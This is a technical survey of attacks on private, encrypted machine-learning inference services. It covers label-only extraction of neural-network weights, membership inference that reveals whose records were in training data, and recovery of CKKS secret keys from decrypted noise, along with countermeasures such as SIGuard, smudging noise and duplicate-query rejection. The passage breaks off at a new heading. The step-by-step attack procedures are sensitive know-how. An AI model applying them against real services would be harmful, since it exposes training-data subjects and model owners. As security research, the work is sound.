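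With d inputs, the surface where a first-layer neuron switches has d − 1 dimensions, and the client can see only a (d − 2)-dimensional part of it at a bend. Two different bends from the same neuron are normally enough to determine the surface, so the client has to find many bends, work out which ones belong to the same neuron, and recover the signs.

The client uses most of its labels to find bends in the boundary. It locates a boundary point by binary search and follows the boundary until it turns. It then measures the boundary's direction on each side of the bend, and each measurement takes one binary search for every input feature except the first. For a 784-pixel image, the two measurements take 1,566 searches per bend.

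### The first attack, on up to four hidden neurons

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (ASIACRYPT 2024) presented the first attack that recovers the parameters of hidden layers from labels alone. The largest networks it targeted had about 100,000 parameters, but nearly all were the input weights of two or four hidden neurons. One network had 25,120 inputs, four hidden neurons and a single output that separated two classes. The attack located boundary points to within 10⁻¹⁶, used 107 million labels and took at most several hours on one processor core. The largest error in any parameter was about 10⁻⁷.

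For a network with n hidden neurons, the client collects several times 2ⁿ boundary points rather than looking for bends. It measures the boundary's direction at each point with the routine for linear models. The client needs n + 1 points with particular combinations of active neurons, but can't tell from the labels which points these are. It therefore tries every set of n + 1 points, solves the resulting equations and discards candidate networks whose labels differ from the service's.

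The number of steps grows roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k), where k is the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer, this is about 8 million steps for four neurons and about 10³⁴ for ten. The number of parameters has little effect, so recovery was feasible for a network with 100,000 parameters but not for one with ten hidden neurons.

### A polynomial-time attack

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (EUROCRYPT 2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues replaced this search with an analysis of bends. They showed how to tell whether two bends belong to the same neuron. The visible parts of the switching surface fit into one flat surface if the bends share a neuron, and almost never do otherwise.

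To find a neuron's sign, the client starts at one of its bends and moves along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the active side, the neuron's output changes with each step and affects the later layers, so the next bend usually comes sooner. A rough calculation suggests that later neurons change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and the measured ratio was about 1.2. A single comparison can give the wrong sign, so the attack takes a majority vote over at least 100 bends per neuron in the first and fourth hidden layers and 1,000 in the second and third.

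The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. On a machine with 256 processor cores, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and the signs about 8.5. The recovered weights were usually accurate to 18 bits or more.

However, the experiment used more than labels. Carlini and colleagues read the boundary's direction from the network's internal gradients instead of measuring it, and they assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time needed to group the bends, which they expected to take weeks for a million bends. The result therefore supports each step of the method, but it doesn't show that a client with access only to labels could have copied this network in a day.

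### Neurons that never switch off

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that the polynomial-time claim holds only if the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. A neuron that is active for every input never causes a bend. In accurate trained networks, they found neurons that stayed active or inactive through many queries, and for some neurons the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth.

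An attacker can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it adds nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on passes its sum to the next layer, so leaving it out makes the attacker's inputs to that layer wrong.

Ito and colleagues propose recovering the effect of an always-on neuron from the next layer. If the neuron's output h = w·z + b is always positive and a neuron in the next layer multiplies it by v, the later neuron receives vw·z + vb. The attacker can estimate this linear term in z from the later neuron's bends. The resulting copy may have different parameters, but it gives the same labels as long as the always-on neurons stay on.

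The polynomial-time claim therefore doesn't hold for every network if the goal is to recover every parameter. Carlini and colleagues had already excluded neurons that don't affect the boundary, but considered them unlikely in normally trained networks. The objection shows that this assumption becomes less safe as networks get deeper. The objection matters less to a client who only wants a working copy and so doesn't need to see the rare switches.

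### Grouping bends in minutes

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) made the grouping step much faster. The earlier method runs a slow matrix calculation on every pair of bends. The new method computes one vector for each bend, which should be almost parallel to its neuron's weights. Two bends probably belong to the same neuron if their vectors point in the same or opposite directions, which can be checked with an inner product. For 2,000 bends, this cut the grouping time from about 847 hours to about one minute.

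A second method also runs a matrix calculation on pairs of bends, but for each pair it uses only the four vectors perpendicular to the boundary, one on each side of each bend.

They tested both methods on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, using only labels to recover the signatures. The results for the first layer come from the one-vector method, and those for the second and third layers from the four-vector method:

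| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Labels | Time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The table shows how much harder the deeper layers are to recover. On the 3,072-input CIFAR-10 architecture, Chen and colleagues still read gradients from inside the network to find the bends. From 100,000 bends, they recovered 238 of the 256 signatures in the second layer.

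Attackers can also extract convolutional networks from labels, using a polynomial-time attack that Li, Gong and colleagues presented in May 2026. Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in 12.65 hours with 2.1 billion labels. Convolution helps the attacker because it applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the attacker can learn about the same weights from the bends of different neurons.

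### The first complete attack on trained networks

By then, Carlini and colleagues had added a complete attack that used only labels, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that that network's specially constructed weights make the signs much easier to find. On a trained network, a client following the boundary has to measure the boundary's direction again after many of the bends, and small errors can look like new bends.

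Their own method, published in September 2026, finds the signs without sending more queries. When a neuron switches on, it adds a multiple of its weights to the vector perpendicular to the boundary. That vector therefore tends to align more closely with the neuron's weights on the active side, in either the same or the opposite direction. In the two-neuron example, the perpendicular vectors at (2, 3) are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and h₂'s weights are (1, −1). The cosine of the angle between h₂'s weights and the perpendicular vector is 0 for (1, 1) and 0.89 for (3, −1), so h₂ is active on the side with (3, −1).

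In a trained network, many neurons have similar weights, so a single bend gives less clear evidence of a neuron's sign. Ito and colleagues correct for directions that are common within the layer and combine the evidence from about 50 bends. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five. Walking along the boundary from the same 50 bends gave the right sign for 337 of the 510, even when the method had access to the network's internals. Both methods started from exact signatures.

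The complete attack was tested on networks with 784 inputs, 10 classes and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. It recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The largest error in a hidden neuron's weights, after scaling the weights to length one, was 9.34 × 10⁻⁶. The attack used about 5.3 billion labels for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six. Once the bends were collected, recovering the signatures took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes per network.

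The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise test inputs, which doesn't directly measure how often they would agree on real pictures. None of the networks had a neuron that was always on, so the problem that Ito and colleagues had raised a year earlier didn't arise.

Each bend took about 265,000 labels. If that number grows in proportion to the number of inputs, a million bends in the larger CIFAR-10 network would take about a trillion labels.

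### Combining extraction with distillation

An attacker who recovers only some of the neurons can train the rest on labels. *Extraction meets Distillation*, from October 2026, keeps the recovered weights fixed while it fits the missing biases, weights and output layer. For its two smallest artificial networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of inputs. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, agreement was only 56.4% and 58.3%, though higher than with distillation alone.

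The extraction stage uses gradients, hidden activations and even the original network's weights, so this isn't yet an attack from labels alone. When the experimenters withheld those weights from the sign search, more signs came out wrong, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. Close agreement is therefore poor evidence that an attacker has found the true parameters.

The experiments also covered Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial network, the method recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Leaky ReLU didn't have this advantage in every layer and network.

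### Billions of labels at encrypted speed

The table multiplies the published query counts by three different times per label. An ordinary service might take one millisecond per label. The last column assumes 74 seconds, which is FHEON's 13 seconds for a digit plus the low estimate of 61 seconds for a ten-class argmax.

| What the attacker recovered | Labels | At 1 ms | At 1 second | At 74 seconds |
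|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden neurons, 784 inputs | 1.3 million | 22 minutes | 15 days | 3 years |
| Four hidden neurons, 25,120 inputs | 107 million | 30 hours | 3.4 years | 250 years |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 24 days | 66 years | 4,900 years |
| Four hidden layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | 62 days | 170 years | 12,500 years |
| Six hidden layers of 16 | 106 billion | 3.3 years | 3,300 years | 250,000 years |

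These times assume that the service answers one query after another. The attacker can search for different bends at the same time, so a service with 1,000 machines could answer the queries for the four-layer network in about 12.5 years. Faster bootstrapping or packing several inputs into one ciphertext would shorten this further. But at a hundredth of a cent per label, the attacker would still have to pay about $530,000 to copy the four-layer network, when anyone can train a similar one on public data in minutes.

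These attacks need far more labels than distillation does. The four-layer attack uses about 390,000 labels per parameter, whereas Kanpak and colleagues needed about four per parameter for a 90% copy of a linear head. A service that limits its clients to a few thousand labels to prevent rough copies therefore does not need a separate limit to prevent exact ones.

Future attacks could need far fewer labels. Specifying the four-layer network's 13,546 parameters to 16 bits each takes about 217,000 bits, or about 65,000 labels at 3.32 bits per label. The published attack uses about 80,000 times as many. It uses nearly all of them to collect bends, the step that Ito and colleagues identify as the main one to improve.

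### Precision and activation functions

Speed aside, an encrypted service may not meet the assumptions behind these attacks. The complete attack requires a known architecture, ReLU activations, very precise arithmetic and freedom to submit any input. Encryption helps the attacker with the last requirement, because a server that can't decrypt its inputs can't reject random noise. A CKKS client can also encrypt numbers with many decimal places, while an ordinary image service might accept only 256 levels per pixel.

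Precise labels are harder to get. In the 2024 experiments on a small network that told 2s from 3s, the largest parameter error was 0.00003 when the attacker located the boundary to within 10⁻¹⁴. At 10⁻¹², the error was 0.0045, about 150 times as large. Phoenix guarantees a correct comparison only if two scaled scores differ by at least 0.00004. This threshold is a difference between scores, while the attacker's precision is a distance in the input, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the published procedures would probably fail without changes.

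An attacker could partly make up for this by taking longer steps when measuring the boundary's direction, because the same error in locating a point then causes a smaller error in the angle. But each step has to stay within one linear region, and adding neurons divides the input space into more regions.

Quantization also hinders these methods. The TFHE digit classifier that Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked takes 4-bit inputs, which would hide the tiny changes the methods rely on. But its weights also have only 4 bits, so an attacker who could get a rough estimate of each weight by some other method could identify its exact value.

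Many CKKS networks replace ReLU with a polynomial. If the polynomial closely imitates ReLU, the boundary still appears to bend sharply at a coarse scale, and a modified attack might work. If the network squares its sums instead, as the targets of PI-Attack did, the boundary curves smoothly, without the sharp bends the attack relies on.

That doesn't make squaring safe. With one hidden layer, the difference between two classes' scores is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. For 784 inputs, it has 785 × 786 / 2 = 308,505 coefficients, however many hidden neurons there are. Each boundary point gives one linear equation in these coefficients, so 308,504 suitable points determine them up to a common factor. At 16 labels per point, that is about 4.9 million labels, roughly a thousandth of what the four-layer ReLU network required. Whether the equations could be solved accurately with imprecise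 labels is uncertain. With three squaring layers, the polynomial has degree 8 and up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ coefficients, too many for this approach.

Two-party protocols match the setting of the published attacks more closely, because they can compute ReLU and argmax exactly on fixed-point numbers and the client usually learns the architecture. They are also faster, but even at a tenth of a second per label, the four-layer attack would take 17 years of consecutive queries. The limited precision of fixed-point numbers could also prevent the attack from working.

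## Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, doesn't require the model's parameters. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that uses cancer patients' physical measurements to predict how they will react to a drug. All the training records come from cancer patients, so anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was among them learns that the neighbour has cancer. The attacker already has the record, and the simplest attack uses the model's scores to infer whether it was in the training data. Encrypted argmax hides those scores, but an attacker can get much the same information from labels.

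### Why scores give members away

Models tend to be more confident on their training examples than on new ones. Training raises the score of the correct class on each example, and a model with enough parameters also fits quirks of individual examples that new ones don't share (overfitting). The attacker submits a record and guesses that it was in the training data if the highest probability is above some threshold.

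Even a single label reveals some of this. In the gap attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the service labels the record correctly. If half the tested records are members, the share of right guesses is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

If a model classifies 100% of its training examples and 80% of new ones correctly, the attacker therefore guesses membership correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

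An attack can have high average accuracy without identifying any member confidently. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) while keeping the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it mislabels as members) at 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this test. The paper's own attack, LiRA, found ten times as many members as they did at low false-positive rates. In LiRA, the attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target, some with the record in question and some without, then checks which group's confidence the target's score resembles more. Both groups give an easy photograph a high score, so a high score alone is not evidence of membership.

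### Distance in place of confidence

Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed how to replace the missing score with the distance from the record to the decision boundary. In a two-class linear model with score w·x + b, that distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If ‖w‖ is 5, a record with a score of 10 lies 2 units from the boundary, and one with a score of 20 lies 4 units away. Ranking records by distance is then the same as ranking them by confidence. For deep networks this is only a conjecture, based on the observation that they are roughly linear close to the data.

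The client can measure a record's distance from the decision boundary with the same searches that attackers use to change predictions, such as HopSkipJump. A record that the service mislabels gets a distance of zero. Cruder methods also work. The client can add random noise to many copies of the record, or slightly shift and rotate copies of an image, and count how many keep their label.

On CIFAR-10, the distance attack did at least as well as an attack with full confidence scores. On data other than images, an attack that added noise to the record and sent 10,000 queries came within four percentage points of one with full scores. These models had small training sets and overfitted badly, which makes any membership attack easier. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

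According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), most earlier label-only attacks fail at low false-positive rates because some non-members lie far from the decision boundary and some members lie close to it. No single distance threshold therefore separates the two groups. LiRA solves the same problem by comparing a record's score with the scores it gets from models trained with and without that record, but this requires access to scores.

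### One query per record

Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, found a way to make that comparison with one label. OSLO stands for "one-shot label-only". The attacker needs labelled data of the same kind as the training set and works in three steps:

1. Train several surrogate models on that data. None of them has seen the record in question.
2. Alter the record little by little, using some surrogates to choose the direction of the change and the others to decide when to stop. The change is large enough once the second group's confidence in the correct class falls below a set level, such as 1%.
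3. Send the altered record to the service. If the service still gives the correct label, guess "member".

The alteration is just large enough to fool models that never trained on the record. Fooling a model that did train on it usually takes a slightly larger alteration. The size varies by record, so a photograph that is easy to classify gets a larger alteration. On CIFAR-10, stopping as soon as the label flipped on the surrogate models would have wrongly identified 30.8% of non-members as members. Waiting for 1% confidence reduced this to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of members found from 61.0% to 7.8%.

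The main test used CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 images. The attacker had another 25,000 images and trained 18 surrogate models with other architectures.

| False-positive rate | Members found by OSLO | Members found by the best earlier label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 18.9% | 2.7% |

The first row depends on very few images. Peng and colleagues tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means mistaking one non-member for a member. At that rate, OSLO found 67 members and the earlier attack found three. The second row is more reliable because it allows ten such errors, and OSLO still found seven times as many members as the earlier attack.

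An attacker's accusations are also less reliable when fewer of the candidates are members. In the balanced test, 67 of 68 accusations would be right. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, testing 100,000 candidates would produce 67 correct accusations and 99 false ones.

For an encrypted service, the number of queries matters more than the success rate. The boundary attacks in the comparison used about 6,000 labels per record. With FHEON's ResNet-20 and the estimated overhead of a ten-class argmax, 6,000 labels would take one to two months, while the single label OSLO needs would take 8 to 15 minutes. A limit of 1,300 labels per client, like the one for AG-News in HE-OFT, would still let a client using OSLO test 1,300 people.

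OSLO's main requirement is the extra data. A laboratory's competitor might have thousands of similar patient records, but a curious neighbour would not.

A later attack uses more than a single query per image to get a finer measurement. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, move the image towards pure white in equal steps and count the steps until the label changes. They do the same on shadow models trained without the image. If the shadow models' labels change after 10 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the target model's label changes after 16, the target takes more steps than about 98% of models trained without that image would. This takes 5 to 30 queries per image, after a one-time round of 20,000 queries to label the data for the shadow models.

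An attacker can also copy the model first and run the membership test on the copy. *LoMime* (2026) reports that this comes within about one percentage point of attacking the original on shopping, location and hospital data. The attacker sends all its queries while copying the model, so testing another person takes no further queries. A query allowance too small to make a good copy should help against this attack.

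### Altering the scores inside the protocol

*SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) protects the answers of secure inference while still returning the scores. Encrypted services usually compute softmax only approximately, and the paper first shows that the resulting small errors in the probabilities don't hide who was in the training data. With one close approximation, an attack on a model trained on location records was right 99% of the time, about the same as without encryption. A cruder approximation raised the accuracy of the LiRA attack on CIFAR-10 from 60% to 87%.

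SIGuard runs on three servers that hold secret shares of the model and the client's input, and it assumes that at most one server tries to learn the private data. Before the servers compute the final probabilities, they add noise to the logits, which they choose with MemGuard, an earlier defence for unencrypted services. The model owner trains a small network to predict, from a vector of probabilities, whether an input was in the training data. The servers then adjust the noise step by step until the network's output favours neither answer, while keeping the predicted label unchanged and the noise as small as they can.

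MemGuard normally stops when it finds suitable noise, and the number of steps it takes depends on whether the record was in the training data. For a model trained on Texas hospital records, no training record needed more than 160 steps. A curious server could count the steps and tell a client it colludes with. SIGuard therefore always runs a fixed number of steps, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 30 by making each step larger.

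The table gives the share of correct guesses without and with SIGuard for three of the five attacks they tested:

| Training data | Neural-network attack | Confidence threshold | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.6% → 50.3% | 58.4% → 57.4% | 62.0% → 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.9% → 54.5% | 73.0% → 67.1% | 82.6% → 67.2% |
| Tissue images | 77.0% → 50.9% | 72.1% → 54.5% | 69.6% → 61.6% |
| Location records | 98.9% → 51.9% | 92.4% → 50.0% | 71.7% → 71.0% |
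| Texas hospital records | 78.0% → 53.9% | 75.9% → 58.4% | 72.7% → 72.6% |

The abstract's claim that SIGuard brings attacks down to around random guessing holds for the neural-network attack, which most resembles the network SIGuard is designed to confuse, but LiRA hardly changes on the last two datasets. LiRA's 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 55.9% of the time. SIGuard does better at low false-positive rates. On the location records, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it cut the share of members that LiRA found from nearly 10% to below 1%.

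The figures for CIFAR-100 are close to what an attacker could achieve from labels alone. In another test by Wang and colleagues, an undefended CIFAR-100 model had a training accuracy of 96.8% and a test accuracy of 62.2%, so the gap attack would be right 67.3% of the time. SIGuard can't prevent this attack because it leaves every label unchanged. Wang and colleagues treat label-only attacks as out of scope, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues had already found that MemGuard barely affects such attacks.

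A service that returned only the label would reveal no more than SIGuard, since anyone who receives SIGuard's scores can read the label from them. It would also be faster. SIGuard adds 1.09 seconds to the 3.29 seconds that a ResNet-34 takes on a local network. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection with a 20-millisecond delay, it adds about two minutes to a run of more than 11 minutes. To keep the label fixed, SIGuard computes an argmax twice in each of its 30 steps and three more times when it checks the result. On the local network, these 63 argmaxes take about 0.16 seconds, or 15% of the time SIGuard adds, so the single argmax that a label-only service needs would take about 3 milliseconds.

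Some clients need scores, which is the reason to prefer SIGuard. Wang and colleagues mention a client who doubts the predicted label and wants to know which class came second, or whether to ask a human. The servers alter the scores, which makes them less reliable for this purpose, although SIGuard tries to keep the changes small.

### Near chance with the model in plain sight

Kanpak and colleagues tested membership inference on HE-OFT, the service in which several organisations share an encrypted linear head and receive only labels. Their security theorem had left open how much an attacker can learn from Q_tot label queries, the term δ(Q_tot). A further proposition gives it a ceiling:

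δ(Q_tot) ≤ δ_wb,

where δ_wb is the best that an efficient attacker could do with the head in plaintext. The proof is short. An attacker who holds the head can compute the answer to any query without asking the service. It can therefore run any query attack on its own machine and reach the same conclusion, up to the negligible chance of breaking the encryption. The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of queries, so it holds even if the allowance is far too generous. Like the theorem, it assumes an honest server and well-formed queries.

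To estimate how well an attack could do at best, they gave the attacker the head in plaintext and ran LiRA with 64 simulated federations as shadow models. They tested 2,000 candidates on the three text tasks from the extraction experiment. They also tried LiRA on a copy made from 200,000 labels, and OSLO on the label service. The area under the curve in the table is the chance that an attack ranks a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

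| What the attacker has | Attack | Area under the curve | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared head in plaintext | LiRA | 0.49–0.53 | 0.8–2.3% |
| Copy made from labels | LiRA | 0.48–0.50 | 0.9–1.7% |
| Labels only | OSLO | 0.47–0.52 | not reported |

Here the client could send an altered feature vector directly to the head, which gave OSLO an advantage it lacks against an ordinary service.

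Label-only output can't explain these results, because the attacker in the first row didn't need labels. The proposition's ceiling would also apply if HE-OFT returned scores, because an attacker who holds the head can compute scores as easily as labels.

The better explanation is that the head has little room to memorise individual examples. It is a single linear layer, and each client trains it for only 200 steps before the server averages the results. For AG-News, it has 3,072 weights and up to 20,000 training examples. With 20,000 examples, Banking77 would average only 260 for each of its 77 classes, not the thousands that Kanpak and colleagues mention, yet the attack stayed near chance there too.

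A model with more trained parts leaked more. Kanpak and colleagues built a version that also merges the clients' adapters, which adjust the backbone, and publishes the result. Against this version, LiRA reached an area of 0.58 on Banking77 and 0.69 on the image task CIFAR-100, where it found 7.2% to 8.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. They didn't run the attack on the head alone for CIFAR-100, so the two versions can be compared directly only on Banking77.

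One simple test seemed to contradict the main result, but it was detecting rare classes rather than membership. The test guessed "member" whenever the head labelled an example correctly, which gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 on Banking77. Each client had set aside at least one example of every class it held, so the non-members included more examples of rare classes, which are harder to label. LiRA avoids this problem by judging each example against shadow models' outputs for that same example.

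The tests can't rule out a leak that affects only a few people. With 1,000 members, results at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rest on two to four examples. The simulated federations also gave every client the same distribution of classes, so the results may not hold where one organisation supplies all the examples of a class.

A service with a deeper, overfitted model would have to reduce the leak during training. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found only two defences that clearly worked against label-only attacks: strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each record's influence. Both can make the model less accurate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, differentially private training reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy from 88.7% to 44.4%.

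## When the answer contains more than a label

The attacks on label-only services described so far assume that the client decrypts only one class number. An encrypted service can reveal more through its arithmetic, its noise, or what it shows the client during the computation. The client may then recover scores, or even the model, from far fewer answers than a label-only attack needs.

### Queries outside the comparison's range

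A CKKS comparison is a polynomial that imitates the sign function only for differences between −1 and 1. One of the simplest is

p(x) = (3x − x³) / 2,

which leaves −1, 0 and 1 where they are and moves other numbers in that range away from zero. Suppose a service has two classes and one feature x, which lies between 0 and 1 for honest clients. The scaled difference between the two scores is D = 0.4x − 0.2. The server returns (1 + p(D))/2, which should be close to 1 for class A and close to 0 for class B.

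A dishonest client encrypts x = 8. Then D is 3, p(D) is −9, and the client decrypts −4. It also sends x = −7, which gives D = −3 and an answer of 5. Neither answer is a label. If the client knows the polynomial, it can solve p(D) = −9, whose only real solution is 3, and find −3 from the second answer in the same way. It then has two equations, 8w + b = 3 and −7w + b = −3, which give w = 0.4 and b = −0.2. The client has copied the model with d + 1 = 2 answers, the same number it would need if the service returned scores.

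Realistic comparisons make this harder because they apply several polynomials in a row. Six applications of p turn 3 into a number with almost 200 digits, far more than a ciphertext can hold, so the client would decrypt a meaningless value. The client would have to find inputs for which the output neither overflows nor settles at 1 or −1. Several values of D can also produce the same output. The bound that Kanpak and colleagues give for label queries doesn't cover these queries.

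The server can widen the range by scaling the scores down further, but a client can respond with larger inputs. With Phoenix's polynomials, keeping the same resolution over a range ten times as wide takes about five more levels. A more direct solution is a range proof, in which the client would attach a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the encrypted values, that they lie within the permitted range, and that the ciphertext's noise is small. HE-OFT's measured times don't include such proofs.

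Two-party protocols give some idea of how much extra work it takes to check a client's behavior. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) reports that MUSE needs about 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the protocol it extends. MUSE's successor, SIMC, reduced the communication by a factor of more than 28, and CRISP cuts SIMC's communication by up to 94%. These systems check that the client passes the correct values from one layer to the next, which is a different task from proving that a query is in range.

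### Near-ties

Honest inputs can also produce values that aren't labels. If the server in the example applies p six times, an input with D = 0.2 gives an answer of 0.998, which is close enough to 1. But x = 0.55 gives D = 0.02, and the answer is 0.61. The client can work backwards through the six applications of p to recover D.

From labels alone, the client could find the boundary at x = 0.5 but not the scale of the scores. From the near-tie, the client can also work out that D rises by 0.02 when x rises by 0.05, so the weight is 0.4. It would still need the server's scaling range to convert this weight into raw scores. A client that searches for the boundary ends up at near-ties anyway, so it needs few extra queries to get such a value.

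HE-OFT carries the class numbers through its tournament, so a near-tie between classes 1 and 3 could presumably decrypt to 2.2. In 150 test decryptions, the result was never more than 0.13 away from the correct integer. An honest client rounds it to get the right label, but a curious client can also keep the unrounded number. Any part of the deviation caused by the comparisons contains information about the scores.

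HE-OFT's final mask is a single multiplication by a known vector. It removes any scores left in other slots, but it can't clean the slot that holds the label. It also can't clean a one-hot vector, because every slot is part of the answer and the server doesn't know which one should contain the 1.

Sharper comparisons shrink the interval in which near-ties occur but can't remove it. If the server makes the interval ten times narrower, a client using binary search needs only three or four more labels to reach it.

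The server could instead convert the last comparison to TFHE, whose table lookup returns 0 or 1 even when the scores are too close for it to pick the right one. It could also add random noise to the class number. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would obscure the fraction, but an honest client would still almost always round to the right label. A client could average this noise away by repeating the query, as with RobPI.

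### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS leaves a small error in every decrypted result, and that error can reveal the secret key. Take a toy ciphertext made of two numbers, c₀ = 5,340 and c₁ = 1,234, with all arithmetic modulo 10,007 and a secret key s = 5. Decryption computes

c₀ + c₁s = 11,510, which is 1,503 modulo 10,007.

If the message was 1,500, the remaining 3 is noise. Anyone who has the ciphertext and learns 1,503 can subtract c₀ and divide by c₁ to get the key, 5. The same calculation with the exact message, 1,500, gives 5,787, which is not the key. An exact scheme rounds the noise away before anyone sees the result, but CKKS leaves it in as part of an approximate answer.

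Real ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but the same equation holds. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, used it to attack four major libraries: HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. They computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on encrypted data, running each setting 100 times. In most settings, they recovered the key every time, and each run took at most about a minute. The attack failed mainly in extreme settings in which rounding during decoding changed the result slightly. Li and Micciancio argue that a slower attack could still succeed there.

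The attacker doesn't have to tamper with anything. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that encrypt their records under one key and upload them to a cloud service, which answers an investigator's statistical queries. A single decrypted average could give the investigator the key, which decrypts every hospital's records. CKKS's original security proof didn't rule this out, because its definition of security didn't cover attackers who see decrypted results.

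In an ordinary private classification service, the client holds the key and doesn't share the decrypted answer, so the server lacks what it would need for an attack. *mmFHE* (2026), a system for encrypted radar sensing, relies on this argument. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the risk arises when someone publishes the results or shares them with anyone who isn't fully trusted. Narasimhan's demonstrations use OpenFHE's default mode, which lacks the extra protection, and he advises turning that protection on if anyone who sees the encrypted values also receives the decrypted ones.

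The usual protection is to add further random noise to the result. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, however, Nabokov (2024) recovered keys when this noise was sized for the average error instead of the worst case. Li and Micciancio also warn that an attacker who can get the same ciphertext decrypted repeatedly can average the noise away. They suggest deriving the noise from the ciphertext, so that repeated decryptions add the same noise, or rounding the result until it is exact. Rounding suits labels particularly well because a class number needs only a few correct bits, but someone other than the attacker has to do it.

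### HE-OFT's missing margin

In HE-OFT, the clients share a key, the server holds the ciphertexts, and the querying client decrypts the answer itself. If that client and the server collude, they have both the ciphertext and its decryption, which together can reveal information about the key. The clients therefore add smudging noise to the shares they contribute to each answer. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues show that without this noise, threshold versions of CKKS are insecure, as are those of the exact schemes BFV and BGV.

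The smudging noise has to be so much larger than the ciphertext's own noise that their sum reveals almost nothing about the ciphertext's noise. The proof that HE-OFT relies on requires a factor of 2^(λ/2), which is 2⁶⁴ for 128-bit security. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that the configuration they measured doesn't meet this condition. It sets the smudging noise to eight times the noise of a fresh encryption, a value taken from the software library's own tests. After the argmax, the ciphertext's noise has a standard deviation of about 7,600 with four classes and 114,000 with a hundred. By their figures, the combined smudging noise from all ten clients has a standard deviation of only about 80.

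The main security theorem therefore doesn't apply to the system as measured, and Kanpak and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this gap. A client submits the same encrypted query repeatedly. The server's computation is deterministic, so each answer contains the same ciphertext noise and new smudging noise. Averaging about 500,000 answers reduces the smudging noise enough to round to the exact value, and the colluding server can then solve for the shared key. With that key, the client and server could decrypt the shared head and every client's uploads.

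At 443 seconds per label, 500,000 repeats would take seven years on one core. A larger coalition would need fewer repeats, because its members know their own smudging noise and can subtract it. If nine of the ten clients collude, only one client's noise remains, and the same formula gives about 50,000 repeats. The Banking77 allowance would give those nine clients about 200,000 labels, so a limit chosen to prevent copying wouldn't necessarily protect the key.

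Kanpak and colleagues therefore require the server to reject duplicate queries. They also recommend raising the smudging noise to 2²⁵, which would increase the number of repeats to about 10¹⁷. The larger noise doesn't change the speed, traffic or labels, and all 150 test decryptions at this setting returned the right label. It still falls well short of the proof's condition, because it is only about 300 to 4,000 times the ciphertext's noise. Meeting the condition in full at the current parameters would require noise larger than the encoded answer.

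### What the noise says about the model

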